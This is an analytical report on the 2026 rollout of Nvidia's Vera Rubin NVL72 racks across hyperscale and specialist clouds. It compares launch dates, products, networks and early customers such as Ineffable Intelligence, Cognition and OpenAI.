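Dell adapts its racks to different buildings, while Microsoft says it designed its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta years ahead for racks like these. In January, it listed revised cooling loops, larger coolant distribution units and busways (metal bars that carry heavy currents) with enough capacity to power the racks. Microsoft's network can already handle the rack's 1,600-gigabit connections, and technicians can swap server trays without much rewiring.

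Microsoft aims to avoid a retrofit, in which builders replace pipes and power lines in a finished data centre. Redmondmag summarised Microsoft's claim as readiness for Rubin "without significant infrastructure changes". If the claim is right, this could save a lot of time, because construction takes much longer than connecting a rack.

The contrast with CoreWeave is smaller than it looks, because CoreWeave also says it plans cooling, networking, storage and software together before it starts building a new data centre. A well-prepared building also does not shorten the tests on the rack itself.

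No one has published a measurement of how much time Fairwater's design saved. Microsoft made its claims in January, before it had announced a working rack. It showed racks arriving at a data centre in August but did not say whether the data centre was Fairwater.

### How much of the wait was preparation?

The published times vary widely because they cover different parts of the job.

| Claimed time | What it covers | Source |
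|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes | Truck's arrival to power-on | Nvidia, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Just over 6 hours | Setting up a Dell rack and starting workloads | Dell |
| 147 hours | Stress test of one NVL72 | Mentat |
| About 10 days | Power-on to GPUs in customers' hands at CoreWeave | theCUBE Research |
| "A matter of weeks" | Bringing GB300 racks into CoreWeave's cloud | CoreWeave |

Even if the 147-hour test came on top of CoreWeave's ten days, the total would be under three weeks. CoreWeave announced its validated rack on 1 June. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that its first cluster customer, the coding-agent company Cognition, brought its cluster up in early September. Routine preparation would therefore account for roughly a fifth of the wait of about 14 weeks.

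The true share is probably larger, because these times come from companies with something to sell and mostly describe mature products. The GB300 was a revision of an existing rack and still took CoreWeave weeks. Vera Rubin has new GPUs, CPUs, switches and cooling, and new designs often have faults that engineers must fix in every unit. CoreWeave has not described any such faults, but it would have little reason to publicise them.

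Supply is still more likely to be the main cause. Nvidia had scheduled production shipments for the autumn and was still increasing output in July. CoreWeave could not offer clusters to many customers until it had many racks, however quickly it could prepare each one. Mujtaba wrote in June that the first systems were for testing and that operations would begin in the third quarter, which is when Cognition's cluster started.

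CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts on 11 August that near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out", as Fortune (2026) reported. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was talking about all of CoreWeave's capacity, most of which must have been older hardware. A sold-out cloud is also a better explanation for why a new customer cannot rent a rack after launch than for why the launch came in the autumn.

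Ineffable Intelligence was already using Google's A5X instance on 21 July, so at least one provider had the new hardware ready for a selected customer by then. This makes it less likely that technical preparation alone explains the later openings, though Google's delivery date is unknown and early access for one startup requires far less hardware than a public service.

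## When did Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle open Vera Rubin instances?

Amazon is the only one of the four hyperscalers that has clearly opened an NVL72 service to all its customers, on 1 December 2026. Google had its first customer on the racks by 21 July and promised general availability for November, but it is unclear whether it met that date. Microsoft and Oracle also had racks running by July, though customers may not have been able to rent them.

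Announcement dates don't reliably show which provider was ahead. Google announced its Vera Rubin instances three months before the first report of a customer using them, while Amazon announced its instances on the day they went on sale.

### Google's A5X

Google announced A5X on 22 April at its Cloud Next conference. Its GB200 instances are called A4X and its GB300 instances A4X Max. Nvidia wrote at the time that A5X "will use" Google's Virgo network and Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network cards, which Nvidia rates at 1.6 terabits per second.

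Nvidia did not give the price of an A5X instance or the number of GPUs in one, either in April or in July. Without the GPU count, it is unclear whether a customer can rent less than a full rack.

The first customer, the London startup Ineffable Intelligence, signed up in June. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported on 16 June that the company had chosen Google's Vera Rubin hardware. Its instance was running five weeks later. The advertising group WPP had also run software on A5X by late October, so Google had given at least one more partner access before the public launch.

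On 21 October, Google and Nvidia announced that A5X would become generally available the following month. Two news reports disagree about where:

- ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), a Russian report, has A5X opening in Europe in November.
- Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), a Ukrainian report, has it opening in November and reaching Europe afterwards.

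A European company that has to keep its data in the region would wait longer under the second version. ServerNews is a slightly better source because it published within about a day of the announcement and linked to Nvidia's post, while the Ukrainian report came out on 27 October. That is weak evidence, so the order of regions remains unsettled. Ineffable's London address doesn't settle the order either, since a customer can rent machines on another continent.

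The Ukrainian headline is also easy to misread. It announces "general availability", but the article beneath it describes a launch still to come.

*What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026), Google Cloud's recap dated 30 November, has an entry on new instances in Compute Engine, Google's server rental service. If A5X had opened in November, it would have fitted there, but the entry covers only Z4M, a series of machines built for storage.

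This is only a weak reason for doubt, because the recap ranges widely, from Google's own AI chips to storage and networking, and Google could have announced an Nvidia product elsewhere. Google's release notes are the right place to check, because they record the day a product changes status. Without confirmation there, this report treats A5X as promised for November.

The October announcement also covered confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips process it so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. Google said it would be one of the first clouds to offer this across a whole rack on bare-metal machines. In both reports, the product is A4X Max, the older GB300 instance. Nvidia lists the same protection as a feature of the Vera Rubin rack, but A5X may not have had it at launch.

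### Amazon's two P7 products

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched two products on 1 December in the P7 series of EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), its computer rental service. Only one of them is an NVL72. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced them at re:Invent, the company's annual conference, as "both available today" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

AWS named the products P7-VeraRubin and P7-Rubin. Buck confirmed the launch on Nvidia's blog the same day, but most of the detail below comes from AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), a machine-written summary of AWS's announcement. The two accounts of the products agree where they overlap. The regions and terms of purchase come only from AiSeek.

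| | P7-VeraRubin UltraServer | P7-Rubin instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 72, in one NVLink domain | 8 |
| An NVL72 rack? | Yes | No |
| First region | US East (N. Virginia) | US West (Oregon) |
| Intended models | Several trillion parameters | Up to about one trillion parameters |
| Predecessor | P6e-GB300 UltraServer | P6-B300 instance |

An UltraServer is AWS's term for a group of servers whose GPUs share a fast direct connection. This one has 72 GPUs, the same number as a full NVL72.

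The size limits AWS suggests make sense if the GPUs in both products have the 288 GB of memory that Nvidia gives for the NVL72. Eight of them would then hold 2.3 TB. A trillion-parameter model fits easily at four bits per parameter, but at sixteen bits it needs 2 TB, which nearly fills that memory.

A customer who rented nine P7-Rubin instances would also have 72 GPUs, but each GPU would share a machine with only seven others, and the remaining 64 would be in other machines. If a mixture-of-experts model were spread evenly over all 72, about 90% of the traffic would cross the scale-out network. In the UltraServer, all of it would stay on NVLink.

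The smaller product's name omits "Vera", which suggests that its GPUs work with a different CPU. But Buck describes both products as "powered by" the Vera Rubin platform, so a company that has "Vera Rubin on AWS" may be using eight-GPU machines. He also writes that AWS and Nvidia are still working to bring infrastructure based on the Vera CPU to AWS, besides the two P7 products.

#### The network between UltraServers

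AWS connects UltraServers with its own technology, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), while Google uses Nvidia's cards. Garman said the new UltraServers use the version of EFA that runs on AWS's seventh-generation Nitro card. Nitro is AWS's family of chips for networking and security.

Each UltraServer can use up to 115.2 Tb/s of EFA bandwidth, or 1.6 Tb/s for each of its 72 GPUs, which is also the most that one of the new Nitro cards can handle. CoreWeave's Spectrum-X design gives each GPU the same bandwidth, so by that comparison, AWS's use of its own card has not reduced the advertised speed.

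AWS's figure of 115.2 terabits per second equals 14.4 terabytes per second (TB/s), the unit Nvidia uses for the 32.4 TB/s it now publishes for the rack. Nvidia probably counts traffic in both directions, which would make the comparable AWS figure 28.8 TB/s. This matches the figure Nvidia published before October and is about 11% below its current one.

AWS groups UltraServers into larger clusters called UltraClusters. It recommends a single UltraServer for running very large models or fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Training one of the largest models from scratch takes several UltraServers, which rely on EFA to exchange data.

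Nitro also does the job that BlueField-4 does at CoreWeave. AWS says it designed Nitro so that nobody, including its own staff, can access a customer's workload, and that EFA traffic is encrypted by default. AWS can also update Nitro while the machines keep running, which matters for training runs that last weeks.

#### What "generally available" means at AWS

Customers can get both P7 products through Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs in advance for a fixed period. This suits a company that needs a rack for a two-week training run. It is less convenient for a company running a service all year, which would need further reservations or a different kind of contract.

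AWS declared its previous-generation GB300 racks generally available on 2 December 2025, but *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) told customers to contact their sales representative to get started. "Generally available" can therefore mean little about how easily customers get access. A published reservation scheme is more open in principle, though a customer still needs a free block on suitable dates.

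The 2025 launch also came during re:Invent week. AWS opened P7 to the public on 1 December, but it may have had P7 ready for some customers earlier and saved the announcement for its conference, so the date of first customer access is uncertain.

Neither product opened in a European region. AWS offers both through its AI Factories, which are for customers who have to control where their data and computing are. AWS installs the equipment in the customer's own data centre, which is a much larger commitment than reserving a rack in Virginia for a fortnight.

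### Microsoft: racks in Azure, but no confirmed product

Microsoft powered on a rack in March, months before the first reported one at AWS. Whether and when Azure customers could rent one is much less clear.

On 21 July, Nvidia listed Azure among the clouds with running racks but did not name an Azure instance. In the same set of posts it named A5X and the startup using it, so it was willing to publicise a rentable product when a partner had one. Mitchell called the July rollout the platform's "commercial arrival", which is too strong a description for Azure. The racks were running in Azure data centres by 19 November, but that does not establish the terms on which customers could use them.

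Microsoft could use the racks without offering instances. It could run its own products on them, such as the Copilot assistants, or run other companies' models and charge for the output. Microsoft Foundry, its service for developers, offers Mistral Medium 3.5 in this way, so developers do not have to rent the hardware. Nvidia's account does not establish that this model runs on Vera Rubin.

Nvidia also wrote in July that Vera Rubin "will power" Microsoft's European AI infrastructure, as part of the expanded partnership with Mistral. Microsoft was among the first companies to bring in Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches. Both facts suggest a large deployment, but neither includes a date for opening instances.

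It is unclear whether Azure had a Vera Rubin instance in preview or general availability by early December. Azure documentation that names the instance and lists its regions and status would settle the question.

### Oracle's CPU service is a different product

Oracle is in a similar position, although in October it opened a service that could be mistaken for Vera Rubin. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported on 28 October that standalone Vera CPUs were generally available on Superclusters, Oracle's large AI clusters.

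These machines have no Rubin GPUs. AI agents need CPUs to run code, use software tools and retrieve data, and a customer may want more CPU capacity without renting more GPUs. Vera CPUs can do this work alongside a model that runs on other hardware, but they can't replace an NVL72. Oracle was ahead of AWS in offering Vera CPUs, as AWS was still working on its Vera service in December.

Roach also reported that Oracle planned to add clusters with Rubin GPUs attached to servers with two Intel Xeon 6 processors each. These machines would use Rubin without Vera, as the name P7-Rubin suggests AWS's do. Oracle could therefore accurately advertise both Vera and Rubin without renting out any NVL72 racks.

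Oracle had racks running by July. Nvidia also named it as an early adopter of switches with co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert electrical signals to light right beside the switch chip instead of in plug-in modules. Nvidia says this design uses a fifth of the power. But the switches are part of the network, and buying them does not make a rack available to customers.

It is unclear whether Oracle or Microsoft had opened an NVL72 instance by early December. The October launch should not be counted as one.

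### The four companies compared

The table covers NVL72 products only, so it leaves out P7-Rubin and Oracle's Vera CPU service. "Unconfirmed" means the public evidence above is inconclusive.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A5X | P7-VeraRubin UltraServer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Unit of rental | Bare-metal instance; GPU count not given | 72 GPUs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
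| Scale-out network | ConnectX-9 cards and Virgo | EFA on Nitro v7, up to 115.2 Tb/s per UltraServer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| First region | Reports conflict on whether Europe came first | US East (N. Virginia) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| How to buy | Unconfirmed | Capacity Blocks; AI Factories | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Racks running | By 21 July | By 1 December | In a lab by 13 March; in Azure by 21 July | By 21 July |
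| Product announced | 22 April | 1 December | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Early access | By 21 July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| General availability | Promised for November; unconfirmed | 1 December | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

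## When did the specialist AI clouds open Vera Rubin capacity?

CoreWeave launched its Vera Rubin service around 1 October 2026, four months after it validated its first rack and two months before Amazon opened its own. CoreWeave was probably providing the racks to large customers under contract, as there is little sign that anyone could rent one on demand. Nebius had a rack by late July and Nscale switched on its first in November, but it is unclear when either company let customers use them.

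### What CoreWeave launched

CoreWeave announced the service at Fully Connected, its conference in San Francisco. Patrizio reported on 1 October that the NVL72 was available in CoreWeave's cloud and that Cognition, the first customer for a cluster, had been running one since early September. CoreWeave kept to the plan it gave in a March press release on Business Wire, when it said it expected to deploy the racks "in production in the second half of 2026".

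In June, CoreWeave advertised an online "launch event" for the NVL72 on 30 June, about two months before Cognition had its cluster. The event was a broadcast about the product and is easy to mistake for the later launch.

Customers run the new racks with the software they already use on CoreWeave's GB200 and GB300 machines. They can use Kubernetes, which starts programs on many computers and restarts them when they fail, or SUNK, CoreWeave's version of Slurm, the program that queues jobs on many scientific supercomputers. They can also choose InfiniBand or Ethernet for the network between racks.

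The storage service can send each GPU up to 7 GB of data per second, according to CoreWeave's June product page. Across 72 GPUs, that is about 500 GB per second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter could in principle load in one second. This lets an operator start another copy of a model quickly when demand rises.

CoreWeave announced a second product at the same time. It has Vera CPUs but no Rubin GPUs, so, like Oracle's CPU service, it is not an NVL72. According to *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, one rack holds up to 128 of these CPUs and can run more than 11,000 isolated environments at once, which AI agents use to run code without affecting anything else on the machine.

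### Could anyone rent a rack?

It is unclear whether CoreWeave declared the NVL72 generally available or in which regions it offered the racks. "Available" could mean open to everyone or sold to a few large customers.

CoreWeave was more specific about earlier racks. It headlined its GB200 launch "Generally Available NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Instances" and gave a region and the identifier customers need to request an instance. When it launched GB300 instances on 19 August 2025, CoreWeave (2025) named one zone, US-WEST-01A, and said more would follow in the coming months. For more information, customers had to contact their account manager or the sales team.

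CoreWeave's price list is the best evidence on renting by the hour. On 4 December, it showed on-demand prices for most of the company's GPUs but had no entry for Vera Rubin. A GB200 machine with four GPUs cost $55.08 an hour, or about $990 an hour for the 18 machines in a full rack. GB300 was still listed as "contact sales", without a price, more than 15 months after its launch. A missing price therefore doesn't mean a product is unavailable, but Vera Rubin did not even have a "contact sales" entry.

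The list covers customers who don't want a long-term commitment, so CoreWeave could have been selling Vera Rubin under contract all along. Its product page suggested this in June, when it gave no availability date for Vera Rubin and invited "select customers interested in large-scale deployments" to request a capacity planning meeting.

In April, well before the launch, CoreWeave disclosed an expanded contract with Meta that includes some of the first Vera Rubin systems. The contract is worth about $21 billion through December 2032, according to CloudZero, a seller of cloud cost-tracking software, which cites CoreWeave's filing with the US financial regulator. In August, Fortune quoted Intrator as saying that CoreWeave's prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs". CoreWeave must therefore have been at least quoting prices for Vera Rubin seven weeks before the launch.

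CoreWeave can also supply a large customer from a data centre that other customers can't use. Its documentation divides its sites into General Access and Dedicated Access zones, the latter presumably for particular customers. In May 2026, nine months after the GB300 launch, only one of the 16 General Access zones it listed had GB300 racks connected by InfiniBand, and none had the Ethernet version. If CoreWeave handled Vera Rubin the same way, it could have had many racks in use and none that a new customer could rent.

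The timing of supply also makes a broad opening unlikely. Production racks began shipping later in October, after CoreWeave's launch, so Cognition's cluster must have consisted of early units, and CoreWeave probably had few to spare.

CoreWeave's release notes add little. Releasebot's *CoreWeave Release Notes*, a third-party copy, has no Vera Rubin entry up to 29 October. Its list of driver updates from 2 October, the day after Patrizio's report, covers GPUs as old as the A100 but omits Vera Rubin. However, the list may include only products whose drivers changed, and the copy has no entries between 10 July and 1 October.

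The notes do show that CoreWeave normally distinguishes between stages of release. It labelled one October feature "private preview", another "public preview" and a July feature "limited availability". A similar label for the NVL72 would settle the question. *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026), published on the day the launch was reported, described Cognition as having "early access" to Vera Rubin. The phrase may refer to September, before the launch, but it fits a service open to selected customers better than one open to all.

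### Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and others

Nebius promised a Vera Rubin service in both Europe and the United States. Nvidia announced the plan in July under a headline about "providing global availability", when Nebius had one rack, in Finland. Below the headline, Nvidia wrote only that Nebius "will be" among the early AI clouds to bring the platform to the two regions. It gave no opening date for either region and named no American site.

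Nebius was also installing Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switches. A single rack would hardly need them, so Nebius was probably preparing a cluster. It is unclear whether customers could rent Vera Rubin from Nebius by early December.

Nvidia had named Nscale and Lambda among the clouds due to deploy Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Nscale met that schedule by switching on its first systems in November. It is unclear whether Nscale had finished testing them or connected any customers by early December.

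The July announcement mentions Lambda only in connection with networking. Nvidia listed the company among the first adopters of its switches with co-packaged optics, which is not evidence that Lambda had received an NVL72.

Crusoe and Together AI, which rents out GPU clusters and sells access to openly available models, may also have opened Vera Rubin capacity, but it is unclear what stage either had reached. The evidence on these two and Lambda is incomplete, and any of the three could have opened a service in the autumn.

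| Cloud | Plan | First rack | First customer use | Open service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Production use in the second half of 2026 | By 1 June | Early September | Launch reported 1 October; general availability unconfirmed |
| Nebius | Europe and the United States, no dates | By late July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Nscale | Deployment in the second half of 2026 | November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
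| Lambda | Deployment in the second half of 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Were the specialists ahead of the hyperscalers?

Google had a customer on its Vera Rubin racks before CoreWeave did, and CoreWeave was ahead of Amazon. Ineffable Intelligence was using Google's A5X by 21 July, at least six weeks before Cognition brought up its cluster on CoreWeave. Ineffable was still testing then, while iXBT calls Cognition the first customer to run production work on CoreWeave's system. CoreWeave may therefore have been the first to run a customer's production work, though iXBT's account is second-hand.

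CoreWeave's announced commercial launch came around 1 October and Amazon's on 1 December. Google had promised to open A5X in November, but Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes*, which cover its AI infrastructure, had no A5X entry in early December. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the notes record the launches of two earlier Nvidia instances, A4 and A4X, but have no launch entry for A4X Max. The A5X launch could also appear in Google's separate release notes for Compute Engine.

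Amazon was first if only confirmed general availability counts. It named a region and a way for customers to reserve a rack. It is unclear whether CoreWeave had done the same.

Amazon may also have gone from hardware to an open service faster than CoreWeave. CoreWeave took 122 days from announcing its validated rack to the reported launch. Amazon opened its service 96 days after Nvidia reported the delivery of its first Rubin GPU, and its racks probably arrived after that GPU. The comparison is not quite fair, because CoreWeave started with early units and had to wait for more, while Amazon started later, when Nvidia was shipping production racks and other clouds had had months to find faults.

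CoreWeave's lead over Amazon has also shrunk, from 105 days for GB300 to about 61 for Vera Rubin. Two launches are too few to establish a trend, especially as both companies launched Vera Rubin at their own conferences, so some of the 61-day gap is due to the conference dates.

### Does specialisation explain CoreWeave's speed?

A common explanation for the specialists' speed is that they run fewer kinds of hardware, so each new machine needs less integration work, and that they have fewer, larger customers, so they can open each machine to one buyer at a time.

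The point about hardware is only partly true of CoreWeave, whose price list has 11 Nvidia GPU products, going back to the A100 from 2020, and 11 CPU server configurations. CoreWeave also supports two networks for the GB300 rack. Google has a wider range, with many generations of Nvidia GPUs and at least four versions of its own AI chip, the TPU. Google still had a customer on Vera Rubin first, so its varied fleet did not prevent an early start.

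How much of the design a cloud changes probably matters more. CoreWeave can build its clusters with Nvidia's own switches and network cards. Amazon had to make the rack work with its Nitro cards and EFA, and Google with its Virgo network. That extra engineering could explain some of Amazon's delay, though Amazon has not given a reason for its timing.

CoreWeave's Goldberg gave a related explanation in a statement that Patrizio reported. She said the company had invested in engineering so that customers could put a new type of rack into production within days, instead of rebuilding their processes for each GPU generation. This is plausible, because the new rack resembles the two before it. But Amazon and Google had also run Grace Blackwell racks, so they could reuse much of their own work too.

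The difference in customers better explains some of CoreWeave's lead. CoreWeave could start with a single cluster for Cognition, and it had a large contract with Meta. A company that sells this way doesn't need a public price, a reservation system or spare racks before it announces a launch. Amazon needed at least a working reservation system for its December opening. The part of CoreWeave's lead that comes from launching a narrower service is weak evidence of how fast it can get the hardware working.

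Hyperscalers can also give customers early access. Google gave Ineffable Intelligence access months before the date it set for general availability, but did not call it a launch.

Early access to racks is another likely cause. Nvidia decides who gets the first units, and it owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August, according to Fortune. The stake gives Nvidia a reason to want CoreWeave to do well, but there is no direct evidence that it affected deliveries. Microsoft and Oracle also had racks by June.

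Being a specialist doesn't seem to be enough to explain CoreWeave's speed, because other specialists were later. Nebius received its first rack after Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, and Nscale switched on its first systems four months after Google had a customer. CoreWeave's speed probably owes more to its size, its close work with Dell and Nvidia, and its early place in the queue. Nebius would be a good test, because its first delivery date is known to within about a week. The case for specialisation would be stronger if Nebius opened a service within two or three months of that delivery.

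## Which customers and AI labs used the racks first, and for what?

The London startup Ineffable Intelligence was the first named customer to use a cloud provider's NVL72, running on Google's A5X by 21 July 2026. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, appears to have been the first to use the racks for production work, on CoreWeave by early October. The largest AI labs had mostly signed agreements or announced plans. OpenAI's software had run on racks in Nvidia's laboratory by July, but there is no clear evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had trained or served a released model on Vera Rubin by early December.

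| Customer | Furthest stage with public evidence | Date | Where | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Production work | By 3 October 2026 | CoreWeave | Running Devin |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Testing in July, research by October | 21 July 2026 | Google Cloud | Reinforcement learning |
| WPP | Demonstration | By 27 October 2026 | Google Cloud | Creative agents for advertising |
| OpenAI | Trial | 21 July 2026 | Nvidia's laboratory | Not specified |
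| Meta | Shipments under way | July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Datadog | Plan | 1 December 2026 | AWS | Training and serving its monitoring models |
| Mistral | Plan | 21 July 2026 | Its own European sites | Its own models, and capacity for others |
| Safe Superintelligence | Agreement | 27 July 2026 | Not specified | Scaling up its research |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Agreement, for early 2027 | 10 March 2026 | Not specified | Training and serving models |
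| Anthropic | Agreement | November 2025 | Microsoft Azure | Running and developing Claude |
| SpaceXAI | Plan, for Vera CPUs only | 25 August 2026 | Not specified | AI agents |

### Ineffable Intelligence and reinforcement learning

Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. His company is building what it calls "superlearners", which learn by acting in simulated worlds instead of from a fixed collection of text. It does not use large language models.

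The method is called reinforcement learning, and it works in a loop:

1. The model, called the policy, receives a description of the current situation and picks an action.
2. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns the new situation with a reward, a number that rates the outcome.
3. After many such steps, a training program adjusts the policy so that it picks well-rewarded actions more often.
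4. The updated policy returns to the simulators and generates new experience.

Simulators often run on CPUs because each copy follows its own branching sequence of events, while the policy runs on GPUs. Data therefore has to cross between the two kinds of chip at almost every step, in thousands of simulations at once, and a slow link leaves expensive GPUs idle. If the fourth step is delayed, the simulators keep using the old policy until the new one arrives, and the experience they produce in the meantime is usually less useful for further training.

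In an NVL72, each Vera CPU exchanges data with its Rubin GPUs at 1.8 TB/s. That is seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6, the standard connection for plug-in cards, according to Tom's Hardware. Each CPU has 88 cores, so a full rack has 3,168 cores to run simulators. NVLink can quickly spread an updated policy among the GPUs.

Silver gave the same reason for choosing the hardware in a statement that Компьютерное Обозрение published in October. He said superlearners need a very fast connection between creating experience and learning from it, and singled out the bandwidth between Vera and Rubin.

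The advantage over Nvidia's older Grace Blackwell racks is smaller than the advantage over PCIe, because Grace Blackwell has the same kind of link at half the speed. The faster link also helps less when the simulator is slow. If each step takes a second to compute, saving a few milliseconds on the transfer hardly matters.

Ineffable was still testing infrastructure in July. By October, Компьютерное Обозрение was describing the company as using A5X to build its superlearners, so Ineffable had probably moved on to research. But Silver's statement was part of Google and Nvidia's publicity for A5X, and he did not report a finished training run or give the number of GPUs.

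### Cognition's work on CoreWeave

Cognition started its cluster in early September and benchmarked its coding model, SWE-2. Patrizio reported that CoreWeave called this the first inference benchmark a customer had run on the platform. iXBT, reporting second-hand on 3 October, wrote that Cognition had also put production work for Devin on the racks. It remains uncertain when Cognition first served Devin's users from Vera Rubin.

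Cognition also measured the racks' speed on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a coding agent repeatedly attempts programming tasks. The system runs the code, perhaps against a set of tests, and turns the result into a reward. Generating the attempts is inference, so a machine that produces tokens faster can also shorten training.

Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, told Gayton that the company's training runs "are always on" and that it keeps looking for new data and reward signals. In July, Nvidia similarly described post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text, as a continuous cycle of reinforcement learning, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*. Nvidia benefits when customers train continuously. Alberti's account is better evidence because it describes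 what one customer does, although he gave it at CoreWeave's conference.

None of this shows that Cognition trained SWE-2 on Vera Rubin. Cognition had the cluster for less than a month before it published its measurements, and Alberti said the company spreads training across data centres in several countries and continents. A later version of the model could therefore be trained partly on Vera Rubin and partly on older machines.

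Alberti also said that one failed replica can bring down a whole training run, and that he wants 99.99% reliability. That allows less than an hour of downtime a year, which is hard to achieve with a new type of rack. Inference is a safer first use because other servers can take over when one fails.

### WPP's demonstration and Datadog's plans

WPP, the British advertising group, used A5X to demonstrate a design for creative AI agents. The agents used Nvidia's Nemotron models. To protect the brands' material, Nvidia's OpenShell software kept the agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what an agent can reach.

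Компьютерное Обозрение reported that one A5X instance ran work that had previously needed a cluster of several machines. This improvement is hard to judge without knowing the size of the old cluster or the number of GPUs in the instance. If one A5X instance is a whole rack, it could easily replace several eight-GPU servers. WPP also called its system a reference architecture, meaning a design for others to copy, so the demonstration doesn't show that its agencies were using the agents for clients.

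Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, was still planning to use Vera Rubin when AWS opened its racks in December. Julien Launay, a senior director at Datadog, said that Vera Rubin "will help us train and serve" the models Toto, which forecasts problems from measurements taken over time, and Scout, which investigates faults. Buck wrote in the present tense that the company "taps into" Vera Rubin, but Launay's wording is the better guide to what Datadog was doing.

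### Did OpenAI use Vera Rubin at scale in the third quarter?

In September 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The first gigawatt was due to run on Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. A gigawatt could power 4,000 NVL72 racks at 250 kilowatts each, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling and networking.

Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed the systems. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia had taken a $30 billion equity stake instead. The smaller investment does not necessarily mean fewer racks, because OpenAI can pay for computing with other money. But such letters are normally not binding, so the original 10 gigawatts was never a firm order.

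The third-quarter date comes from a July press briefing. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, citing Bloomberg, reported that systems were shipping to OpenAI, which planned to adopt them at scale during the quarter. The article's summary, "OpenAI deploying at scale in Q3", presents this plan as fact.

That month Tom's Hardware also reported in a headline that NVL72 racks were "running OpenAI workloads" in Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab. This was a trial, and probably a small one. GamesBeat's *Welcome to the house that built Vera Rubin* describes a press tour of what seems to be the same laboratory, which had 3.8 megawatts of power, enough for about 16 racks at full load. A trial of this size is useful for adapting software and finding faults, but is far too small to serve ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

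There is no clear evidence that OpenAI met the schedule, and two facts make it doubtful:

- Nvidia's production shipments began only in October. OpenAI would have needed a large share of the early units to reach any great scale by 30 September. Even if the plan referred to Nvidia's later financial quarter, the deadline came only a week or two after those shipments began.
- On 1 October OpenAI's newest fast service was running on older hardware. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, wrote that the service ran on Blackwell GPUs.

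The second fact is weak evidence at most, because OpenAI could have been using Vera Rubin for other services or for research. OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, said in Harris's post that the company's models had become very good at programming Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. OpenAI was therefore already writing software for Rubin, as a company would before a large deployment.

It is also unclear which cloud would host the racks. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all supply OpenAI with computing, and all three had running racks by July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named none of them in a statement quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*, saying only that with Vera Rubin "we'll run more powerful models and agents at massive scale".

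### What the other labs had reserved

Anthropic's main agreement is with Microsoft, which announced in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. The hardware is a mix of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin in unstated proportions, so Anthropic could use a great deal of Azure capacity before it used any Rubin GPUs. Azure had Vera Rubin racks running by July 2026, but neither company appears to have linked them to Claude. Wccftech described Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI as "looking to use" the platform.

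Meta was probably further along. In July, The Next Web listed it among the customers Nvidia was shipping systems to, and Meta's contract with CoreWeave includes some of the first Vera Rubin machines. Meta may therefore have had both its own racks and rented ones, but there is no public account of what it ran on them.

Nvidia reported in August that SpaceXAI had announced Vera CPUs would power its next generation of AI agents. SpaceXAI was also among the first buyers of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches, so it was probably preparing a large cluster, but neither purchase is evidence of an NVL72, which is a different product.

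The speedup reported for Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, is probably for the Vera CPU alone, not the full rack. In its account of the tour, GamesBeat reported that Perplexity's model completed jobs 1.5 times faster "on Vera Rubin", but the sentence is in a paragraph about the Vera CPU, and The Next Web names Perplexity as one of the first companies to receive that chip.

Two younger labs signed agreements with Nvidia directly. Thinking Machines Lab, run by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, agreed in March to deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Its target was early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), so having no racks in December does not mean it was late.

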